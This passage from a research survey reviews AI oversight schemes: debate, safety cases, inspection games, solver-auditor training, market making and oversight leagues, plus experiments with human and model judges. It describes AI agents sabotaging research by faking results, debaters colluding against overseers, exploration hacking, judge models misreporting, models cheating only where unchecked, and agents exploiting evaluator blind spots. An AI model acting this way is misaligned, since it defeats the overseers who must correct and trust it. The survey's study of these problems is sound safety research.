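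In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that presents the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her caution fits the 100-step example, where the condition that rules out obfuscation also rules out many honest arguments. In a first training test with small language models, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that the protocol didn't produce truthful reasoning.

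### From a game to a case for deployment

A protocol that rewards honest play doesn't by itself show that a trained system is safe to use. Engineers in fields such as defence argue that a system is safe in a particular setting by writing a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, then the company resets the data centre. Their argument has four premises.

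**The game rewards honesty.** Honesty here means giving correct answers. No answer key exists for new research, so Buhl and colleagues compare the game with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a person judge every branch. The game must give almost the same answers as this process, and those answers must be mostly true. An obfuscated argument makes the answers differ, because the full process would reach the flaw and the players would not. Stability must also hold for the questions that matter, but the sketch leaves a blank where the evidence for this would go.

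The imaginary process can be wrong. Random mistakes by the human judges should average out over training, but biases they share won't. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a player could define a term differently in different branches, as Alice does with "between". Full cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate questions a fresh copy of Alice only about the facts used in the last round.

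According to Buhl and colleagues, the evidence that training reaches the intended play is weak. A proof can show that a good pair of players exists, and flattening rewards can show that training has settled, but neither shows that it has settled on the best play available. Researchers have fast methods for solving games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but a language model has too many strategies to list.

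**Honesty carries over to deployment.** A model might behave well in training and differently afterwards, but continuing the debates and retraining after deployment should keep its incentives the same. The company also trains a copy of the model to check the final paper, and uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. A false paper with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each debate will pass five in a row once in 100,000 attempts on average, but one that exploits a bias shared by all the judges may pass every time.

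**The remaining errors are tolerable.** Buhl and colleagues assume every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that serious sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. The argument depends on how the errors are spread across runs. An average of one bad action in 1,000, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, could mean about one per run or a single run in which every action is bad. Resetting the data centre is supposed to stop the agent from coordinating its errors across runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. They say this premise fails by definition for decisions where one mistake could be disastrous, and that retraining would come too late to support the previous premise.

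Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and present it as a way to identify missing research. Experiments so far address only parts of it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for example, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say they test a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, because they mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which has the developer train the system differently and keep checking it in use. But the sketch covers only research sabotage in detail. Malicious code and escape from the data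 centre would need similar arguments, which nobody has yet written out.

### Players who don't try to win

All of this assumes that both players try to win. Two capable models might instead cooperate against the people running the game. For example, the critic might not point out a flaw, so that the answering model's false claim is accepted. Since both players may be copies of one model, they could coordinate in this way without exchanging messages.

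One reply is that a critic loses reward by staying silent. The game is zero-sum, so a critic that pointed out the flaw would score higher, and training would reinforce that behaviour. Collusion can therefore last only if the critic never tries doing so. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model holds back like this on purpose. Buhl and colleagues want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the players aren't passing up much reward. One advantage they see is that a developer can look for missing reward without having to define or detect a hidden plan.

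Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get such evidence. A developer could freeze one player and train the other further against it, to see whether the frozen player's reward falls. The developer could also draw many answers from a trusted model and check whether the best of them beat the trained model's answers. Examining the network's internal structure might also show whether some extra training data would raise the reward unusually fast. The first method is weak because a critic that avoided an argument during the original training may keep avoiding it in the extra rounds. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees, and they expect the solution to require new methods for looking inside models.

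The judge could also collude, because in their plan a model imitates human judges during training. If that model misreported what people would say, it could make silence the highest-reward strategy, and a search for missing reward wouldn't reveal the collusion. As evidence against this, they propose tests showing that the judge model isn't capable of such deception, but they leave open whether a judge good enough for the job would pass them.

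## Repeated play between a model and its evaluator

Checking a model's answers takes time and money, so an overseer who expects thousands of them has to decide how many to check. The model's behaviour may depend on that decision. Economists use the inspection game to study the same problem between tax inspectors and taxpayers, or police and offenders. One player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for a check, each without first seeing the other's choice.

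### How often to check

Suppose a model gains 2 if it cheats undetected and loses 8 if it is caught. The overseer loses 1 each time it checks, and a check always exposes cheating. If it misses cheating, it loses 10.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Model cheats | Model −8, overseer −1 | Model +2, overseer −10 |
| Model is honest | Model 0, overseer −1 | Model 0, overseer 0 |

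No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the overseer always checks, the model does best by being honest. The checks then achieve nothing, so the overseer stops checking. Once it stops, the model does best by cheating. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

If the overseer checks with probability *q*, cheating earns the model on average

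2(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 2 − 10*q*

The model's average payoff from cheating is zero, the same as its payoff from honesty, when the overseer checks with probability *q* = 0.2. If the model cheats with probability *p*, the overseer loses 10*p* on average by skipping a check and 1 by making one. These losses are equal when *p* is 0.1. So the overseer checks 20 per cent of answers and the model cheats on 10 per cent.

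If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, cheating earns 2 − 20*q*, so checking 10 per cent of answers is enough to make the model indifferent. The harsher penalty halves the checking, but the model still cheats 10 per cent of the time because the overseer's costs haven't changed. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analysed crime as this kind of game between criminals and the police. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the gain from crime doesn't affect the equilibrium crime rate either. It looks for a solution in evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population instead of assuming that everyone already plays the equilibrium.

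To reduce cheating at the equilibrium, the designer has to change the overseer's payoffs. Either halving the cost of a check or doubling the overseer's loss from a miss brings cheating down to 5 per cent. A harsher penalty would also work if it gave the overseer more to gain from catching cheating, for example if inspectors kept part of each fine.

An overseer who can commit to a checking rate in advance does much better. Suppose the overseer commits to checking 21 per cent of answers, and the model adapts to this. Cheating then earns −0.1 on average, so the model stays honest. The overseer loses 0.21 per answer to checking, compared with an average loss of 1 at the equilibrium. With a penalty of 18, any rate above 10 per cent is enough, so harsher penalties do reduce the overseer's losses once it can commit. It is hard to keep checking a model that no longer seems to cheat. A developer can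 write random checks into the training code, which is firmer than a promise, but someone can still cut the budget for them.

### Rewarding an auditor for looking

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to training. They treat alignment as the problem of choosing rewards for two models that learn together, a solver that does the task and an auditor that looks for errors. A reward that improves the solver can weaken the auditor, because an auditor rewarded for finding errors receives less reward as errors become rare. They therefore judge rewards by the behaviour both models settle into, and argue that training has to preserve the auditor's incentive to monitor.

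In the experiment, the solver gets a programming problem and either writes Python code or abstains. The auditor sees the problem and the code, and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or abstains. Reference tests determine whether the code is correct. Both models start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming.

A controller program chooses among eight reward tables, which differ, for example, in how much they reward the auditor for catching a bug or the solver for abstaining. In each of 80 rounds, the controller picks a table, trains the solver and then the auditor under it, and scores the pair on held-out problems. Correct code scores highest, caught bugs and abstentions get smaller positive scores, and an uncaught bug gets a large negative score. The controller more often picks tables that have recently led to high scores, but keeps trying the others.

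On held-out problems, the share of the solver's outputs that were wrong code fell from 62 to 29 per cent. In the three comparison runs, it ended at 60 to 62 per cent. Two of those runs trained both models under a fixed reward table, and the third trained only the solver. Much of the drop came from the solver declining to answer, mostly on tasks it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt every task, it failed on 86 per cent of those it would have skipped, compared with 58 per cent of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it gave fewer wrong answers than the solver trained with simple fixed rewards (57 against 84 per cent), but it also solved fewer problems.

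One of the fixed tables led to the kind of failure the theory predicts. Midway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 per cent of the time. The reward table suggests a simpler cause than the one Agarwal and colleagues give. An auditor that abstained lost nothing even when the code was wrong, but it lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for a malformed test. They attribute the abstentions to too little incentive to keep inspecting once correct solutions became common, but about 60 per cent of the solver's held-out outputs were still wrong at the end.

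The evidence for the controller is weak, since each method had only one main training run. Over the 80 rounds, the controller used each table 8 to 11 times and rated them almost equally by the end, so the benefit may have come from varying the rewards rather than from choosing them well. A run that picked tables at random would help test this.

For tasks without reference tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a version of the overseer's commitment. A judge, which could be a person or a debate, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model sees it. A missed error in the sample can reduce both models' reward, so the auditor now takes a risk when it leaves an error unflagged.

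The sample alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose the auditor never flags anything and a perfect judge reviews 5 per cent of answers. The difference in reward between passing and failing a review then has to exceed 40 (2 divided by 0.05) to deter a model that gains 2 by cheating. In the worked example, where the overseer checks 20 per cent of answers, a difference of 10 makes the model indifferent.

### How far a model resembles an offender

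The analogy with a burglar is useful even if a model doesn't weigh up risks as a burglar does, because training responds to average reward. A 20 per cent chance of a penalty therefore affects training much as it would affect a burglar's decision. A developer also has more control than a police force, and can set the penalty, the rate of checks and the auditor's reward, then run the same situation thousands of times.

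The analogy is weaker for unintentional errors. Offenders usually know that they are breaking a rule, but a model often gives a wrong answer because it can't detect the error. Penalties can't deter such errors, though they can train the model to abstain when its confidence is low, as the solver did.

The worked example also assumes that the model can't tell which answers the overseer will check. If it can, checking 20 per cent of answers deters cheating only on that 20 per cent. This matters most after deployment, when the model may no longer receive reward and its behaviour depends on what it learned in training. A model that learned to be honest only where checks were likely could then cheat freely.

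A judge's mistakes can distort the auditor's incentives. Suppose an auditor gains 10 for each complaint the judge upholds and loses 1 for each check, and the judge wrongly upholds 20 per cent of complaints against honest answers. Even if every answer is honest, the auditor gains an average of 1 per check by complaining every time, so it checks everything. Agarwal and colleagues derive an equilibrium of this kind, in which the model behaves well but the checking may use a lot of resources.

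They don't rely on the equilibrium formula to predict what trained models will do. In laboratory experiments they cite, people check less when penalties rise, as the theory predicts, but offenders respond to the penalties more than it predicts.

### Forecasting where an argument will end

Instead of checking individual answers, an overseer can train a model to predict the outcome of thorough scrutiny. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a game in which a predictor forecasts what a person will believe after hearing the relevant arguments, and an adversary supplies those arguments. For a yes-or-no question, the game runs as follows:

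1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary makes whatever argument will shift that forecast the most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for *T* rounds or until the forecast stops changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The predictor does better when its forecasts are closer to the person's final probability, and the adversary does better when each argument shifts the forecast further. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

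Suppose the question is whether a contract lets a supplier raise its prices next year, and the predictor starts at 0.5. The adversary could cite clause 9, which allows annual increases and would raise the forecast to 0.8. But clause 31 suspends all increases for two years, and citing it would lower the forecast to 0.1, which is a bigger shift. Once the predictor has read clause 31, citing clause 9 leaves the forecast at 0.1. After many such games, the predictor should learn to start near 0.1.

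The name comes from prediction markets. The forecast is like the price of a share that pays $1 if the person ends up saying yes, and the adversary is like a trader who can change the outcome by making an argument. A trader who buys at 50 cents and then raises the probability to 80 per cent makes an average profit of 30 cents a share. Traders can therefore profit from any persuasive argument that the price doesn't yet reflect.

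A stable forecast would show that the adversary can't find another argument that changes the person's expected answer, but not that the answer is correct. People may find a false argument more convincing than a true one, and Hubinger acknowledges that market making shares this problem with debate. The forecast could also stop moving because the adversary has overlooked clause 31, or because the predictor misjudges how people react to arguments.

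The adversary must also care only about its next argument. In the contract example, citing clause 31 first earns it one shift of 0.4. A patient adversary would cite clause 9 and then clause 31, for shifts of 0.3 and 0.7. Debate needs a similar restriction, since a debater that plans beyond the current debate might behave well in training to get later rewards. Hubinger expects the adversary's stricter rule to be easier to enforce, because an overseer only has to detect whether a model plans several steps ahead, not how far ahead it plans.

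Commenters on the proposal doubted that it could settle as many questions as debate. Suppose a person who can only add two numbers at a time wants the total of 1,024 numbers. Two debaters can narrow a dispute about the total to one addition in ten rounds, as in the halving game. In market making, the person has to reach the total from the arguments, which takes about a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's totals for the two halves, leaving the person one addition to check. This works if the predictor is already right about smaller sums. Otherwise its false claims can support each other in a circle, as when 8 − 5 = 2 is justified by 2 + 5 = 8, which is in turn justified by 8 − 5 = 2.

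A commenter also doubted that training would settle on the truth. If the predictor gave the right answer from the start, no argument would change its answer, and the adversary would get no reward. The adversary could do better by varying its arguments at random, so that the predictor couldn't predict which ones the person would hear. For example, if the question is how many of a million coins landed heads and the person can look at only a few, each coin the adversary reveals shifts the person's estimate by half a head. Hubinger answered that the right kind of adversary wouldn't consider how its overall behavior affects the predictor, but he conceded that nobody yet knew whether his methods for training one would work.

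Tests so far don't resolve this. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that existing open models could play the roles, but didn't implement the training. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, also used models with no training for the game, put the same model in both roles and left out the human. They stopped when three consecutive forecasts lay within 0.2 of each other, or after ten forecasts, and compared the last answer with the first. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models and by at most 5 points for the GPT and Llama models, and gpt-oss-20b did worse on four of the five sets of questions. Some of the improvement may come from having more time to reason. The stopping rule is also loose, since forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 count as stable even though the answer has changed from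 no to yes.

### Cycles and oversight leagues

Players can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In the inspection game, suppose each player responds to what the other did in the previous round. When the model cheats unchecked, the overseer checks in the next round. The model then becomes honest, the overseer stops checking, and the model starts cheating again. Over this four-round cycle, the model cheats half the time instead of 10 per cent, and the overseer loses an average of 3 per round instead of 1.

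Real training changes behaviour more gradually, but Agarwal and colleagues cite proofs that common learning methods can also cycle and won't reliably settle at an equilibrium in which players choose at random. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in debate training or when an attacker and a defender train together.

Giving both players a longer memory helps. If each player responds to the other's whole record, the overseer keeps checking until the model's past rate of cheating drops below 10 per cent. In a game this small, the long-run averages then approach the equilibrium rates. But the model still cheats in streaks, and a developer deploys the model as it is at one moment, not its average over training.

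An oversight league is a proposed training scheme that uses past opponents in this way. It borrows from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. An agent tries to win good ratings from an evaluator by any means, and the evaluator tries to spot its tricks. Each trains against the latest version of the other and a mixture of earlier versions. Just as honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, the evaluator might forget how to spot old tricks. Training against earlier agents prevents this, but those agents provide practice only on tricks that they have tried.

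Developers also give the evaluator extra training to keep it ahead of the agent. They can search for the inputs it rates most highly and teach it to reject them, on the theory that such extreme cases exploit its blind spots. They can also simulate the agent's next few updates, so that the evaluator avoids changes the agent could easily counter.

The proposal lists five assumptions:

1. Nobody will be able to define human values exactly before very powerful AI arrives, so any evaluator will be an approximation.
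2. A capable enough agent can fool any evaluator that doesn't improve, and it makes sense to ask which of the two is more capable overall.
3. Human evaluators can't improve fast enough to keep up.
4. The evaluator can be slightly ahead and still leave the agent enough chances to learn.
5. Even a small lead for the agent would be catastrophic, because the agent could use it to make its advantage permanent.

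The second assumption fails if abilities are uneven. An evaluator might be better than the agent at finding bugs but worse at resisting flattery, and the agent needs only one such weakness. The fourth and fifth assumptions together leave very little room for error, because the evaluator learns about its blind spots partly from an agent that exploits them, and under the fifth, one successful exploit might be too many. The league also needs an independent way to recognise a trick that worked, because otherwise nobody can tell the evaluator which of its high ratings were wrong.

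## Experiments with human judges

The proofs and proposals described so far all depend on how well people judge arguments. To test this, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't settle alone, and players who know more than the judge. Early studies created this gap in knowledge with long stories that only the debaters could read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead asked 507 people about discoveries in science and technology.

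### Debates about a hidden story

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Each side had one turn in one study and two in the other. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates didn't improve the accuracy of judges who lacked full access to the text.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited stronger debaters and let the judge decide when to end the debate. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the consultancy condition, a human consultant defended the wrong answer half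 the time and had twice as much space per turn as a debater.

Judges gave a probability for each answer and received the score

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability they gave the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A judge who says 50 per cent and stops at once scores −1. One who asks for two extra rounds and ends at 80 per cent scores −0.42 if the favoured answer is right and −2.42 if it is wrong, so misplaced confidence is costly.

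Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 against 4. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges who faced a consultant would have scored higher on average by answering 50 per cent at the start and stopping. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40 per cent of the time.

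When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was 78 per cent in debates and 80 per cent in consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was a poor debater. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models helped human judges when the arguments were selected for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, standing in for the judge, picked the most convincing. Twenty-one trained human judges gave 953 verdicts. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds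 did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

### Finding evidence or checking it

The judge's main handicap in these experiments is not having read the story, and a debater can remedy that by quoting it. If the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, one genuine quotation in which the engineer tells him answers it, and the judge doesn't have to check any difficult reasoning. Two debaters with opposite aims are good at finding such sentences, because each has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

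Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on reading questions weakens when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. A person who reviews a proof or a computer program usually has the whole text already, and the hard part is checking it.

The results also depend on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not detect this. They expect debates on other subjects to need an equivalent, such as experimental data in physics.

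The comparison with consultancy may also exaggerate the benefit of an opponent. Michael and colleagues made their consultants defend a wrong answer half the time as a deliberate worst case. A model that chose its own answers might be right more often, and would then mislead an unaided judge less.

### Judges who already hold a belief

Michael and colleagues' judges could not know the plots of the stories in advance, so they nearly always started close to 50 per cent. But people who supervise AI systems will often already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore measured people's beliefs before they read a debate.

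The experiment used 100 questions on ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and quantum computers. Each topic has a true and a false general claim, and each question offers a true and a false specific statement that match those claims. For supersonic aircraft, the false general claim is that nobody has built a plane that reliably flies faster than sound. One question asks what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that it banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable.

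Participants first chose between the two general claims, then chose a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the supersonic debate, one copy cited Concorde's commercial service and the American ban of 1973. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The debaters had no verified quotations, and participants were told not to look anything up.

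When one general belief was too common in a condition, Carro and colleagues removed responses at random so that about half of the remaining participants had started with the false belief. This prevented a condition from doing well just because its participants already knew the subject. It also allowed the experiment to detect when debates led people to abandon correct beliefs.

The table gives the percentage of right answers and the average confidence before and after people read a debate or questioned a consultant. The figures in the last two rows come from before participants went on to discuss the question.

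| Condition | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 63.5 | 71.1 |

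The main result is that the share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 in the plain debate condition (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. In the consultancy, 16 of 39 people switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 switched away from it, as would be expected if people follow a consultant whichever side it argues for. Confidence nevertheless rose by 16 points after a consultancy, compared with 10 points after a debate.

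The gain of 16 points in accuracy probably overstates the effect. The people in the last two rows had done the same thing up to that point, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. Debate therefore very probably helped, but by closer to 10 points. The advantage over consultancy is less certain because only 80 people were in that condition. The 324 people ended about 10 points ahead of the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 12.

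It is also unclear whether the benefit carries over to related questions. People who answered a different question after the debate were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which isn't reliably better than guessing. Carro and colleagues see a sign of transfer because this group's final score was similar to that of the plain debate group. But the uncertainty on the difference between the two scores runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a large loss of benefit is also possible.

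### Who gained most

People who started with the false general belief gained 24 points from the plain debate, and those with the true belief gained 9. Neither change is significant on its own after correction. The difference seems to arise mainly because more people with the false belief first chose the wrong specific statement. Those who did so switched to the right one at almost the same rate in both groups, 13 of 36 with the false belief and 6 of 18 with the true belief. Even after the debate, the group with the false belief was right only 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

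People who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more than confident ones, but this could be chance. Confidence after the debate was more informative. Among people who had read a debate on their own question, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of answers given with confidence of at least 75. At a similar cut-off, 94 per cent of answers from Khan and colleagues' judges were right, perhaps because the judges had verified quotations to rely on.

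Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people's beliefs would be weak. Rahman and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2025 on Covid-19 and climate change, where people tend to hold firmer views, and the judges' accuracy improved less. Those judges were also more accurate to begin with, so firmer beliefs may not be the reason.

The questions have weaknesses too. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a specialist might well dispute. The debaters also had to stay consistent with their side's general claim, so the false side sometimes had to deny something as well known as Concorde. A debater who could choose a smaller falsehood would be harder to refute.

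With weaker language models as judges, the results ranged from significant gains to significant losses.

### Adding more judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. After the fact, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it, and to 65 per cent when more confident members' votes counted for more.

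If three judges err independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.6 this is about 0.65, so voting adds 5 points. For *p* = 0.44 it is about 0.41, so voting loses 3 points. The experiment followed the same pattern. After the debate, the majority was right in 83 per cent of the groups where most members had started with the true general belief, and in 42 per cent of the groups where most had started with the false one. Voting therefore does not correct a misconception that most judges share.

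Discussion didn't help either. After people talked the debate over in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent, while confidence rose by 5 points. A discussion with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, added 3 points to accuracy, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

### A persuasive speaker with no opponent

Debate might also fail because its players are too persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked to one persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

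The models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than members of the public. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and had spent about eight hours on paid research. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

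When participants answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for a judge, who gives a verdict straight after the exchange.

The models' lead seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then held the models to roughly human length and speed, which cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Under these limits, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that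 were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied.

Each participant heard only one persuader, so the study comes closest to consultancy. A judge in that position could be convinced of a wrong answer because the speaker made many claims for it, and would have little sense of being misled. But policy opinions have no answer key to check them against, so the size of a shift in opinion isn't an error rate.

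We can only infer what happens with two such speakers. If both can write equally fast, volume no longer favours either side, and each can point out the other's false claims. But the judge must decide which of them to believe, and someone who can't recognise a false claim may not recognise a false rebuttal. The judge can resolve that kind of dispute with a verified quotation, but not with only the speakers' competing assertions.

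The study also supports limiting how much each player may write. Khan and colleagues capped their transcripts at 900 words, and the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments ran to at most 600. We can't infer from either result how people would judge an exchange without such limits. Using a human critic against a model that can write at any length would also be risky.

### How far human experiments can go

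Experiments with people are useful for finding mistakes that a designer can fix. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent this. When judges were at least 95 per cent confident in a debate verdict, they were right only 88 per cent of the time, so a system that treats such verdicts as near certain will accept some wrong ones. Figures like these would also help to check a model that imitates human judges, as in Buhl and colleagues' plan.

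Small samples make it hard to compare designs. An experiment needs nearly 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups that are right about half the time. Carro and colleagues had between 80 and 130 per condition. Michael and colleagues had more verdicts in their debate condition, but those verdicts came from a pool of 19 people. Their consultancies also began four months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants, and their additional checks only partly control for these differences.

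The tasks are also short. A reader can finish a 600-word debate in a few minutes, and the outcome often depends on one or two facts, so debaters have little room to build an obfuscated argument.

None of the players had trained against these judges, which is the most serious gap in the experiments. Michael and colleagues warn that the dishonest side may have a winning strategy that their debaters never found, and that reading the transcripts is unlikely to reveal it. Khan and colleagues picked the best of 16 arguments, which is a very brief search compared with training over thousands of games. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters fixed statements to defend, whereas a trained player could learn which falsehoods people are most likely to accept.

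## Experiments with a weaker model as judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with a language model that is weaker than the players. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from models as well as verdicts from people. A model judge also resembles the scorer a developer would use in training, where thousands of answers must be judged. As in the experiments with people, none of the players trained to win against these judges.

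### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018, when language models were not yet good enough to debate. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six non-black pixels chosen at random. Two players saw the whole image, and each committed to a digit, one right and one wrong. They took turns revealing pixels, and after six pixels the judge chose between the two digits. Neither the judge nor the players were trained on the game. A search program chose the players' moves by simulating how the rest of the game might go.

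The classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the debates. Part of this difference arises because the classifier had ten digits to choose from when it worked alone and only two in a debate.

Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the judge an empty patch where an 8 would have a stroke. Players couldn't fake a pixel, which protected the judge in the same way as the verified quotations in the story experiments.

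### Debate against the judge's own answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models on nine sets of questions. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. For three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article that helped to answer the question. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was at a disadvantage only in ability.

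Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant again argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges answering alone are a stronger baseline. When the article was hidden, debate improved on this baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, though giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

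Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was right 71 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the task type. The judge believed the consultant about as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opposing debater, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones, so overall accuracy was often no higher. They still consider rejecting more wrong answers an advantage for training, because a judge that approves a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

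Using three turns instead of one made no significant difference, and neither did picking the most persuasive of four arguments. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict either had no effect or made the judge perform worse. This may be because developers train models to answer questions but rarely train them to judge debates.

Experiments with newer judges are inconclusive. In those by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read debates (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (p = 0.068, so the drop could be chance). Both models started out far more accurate than the human participants, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

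### One answer and one critic

Elasky and colleagues changed the game so that no model has to defend an assigned answer. One model writes a solution, and another copy of the model acts as a critic, reading the solution and deciding whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the answering model defends its own solution without a critic. The judge sees the full problem and the solution in both cases.

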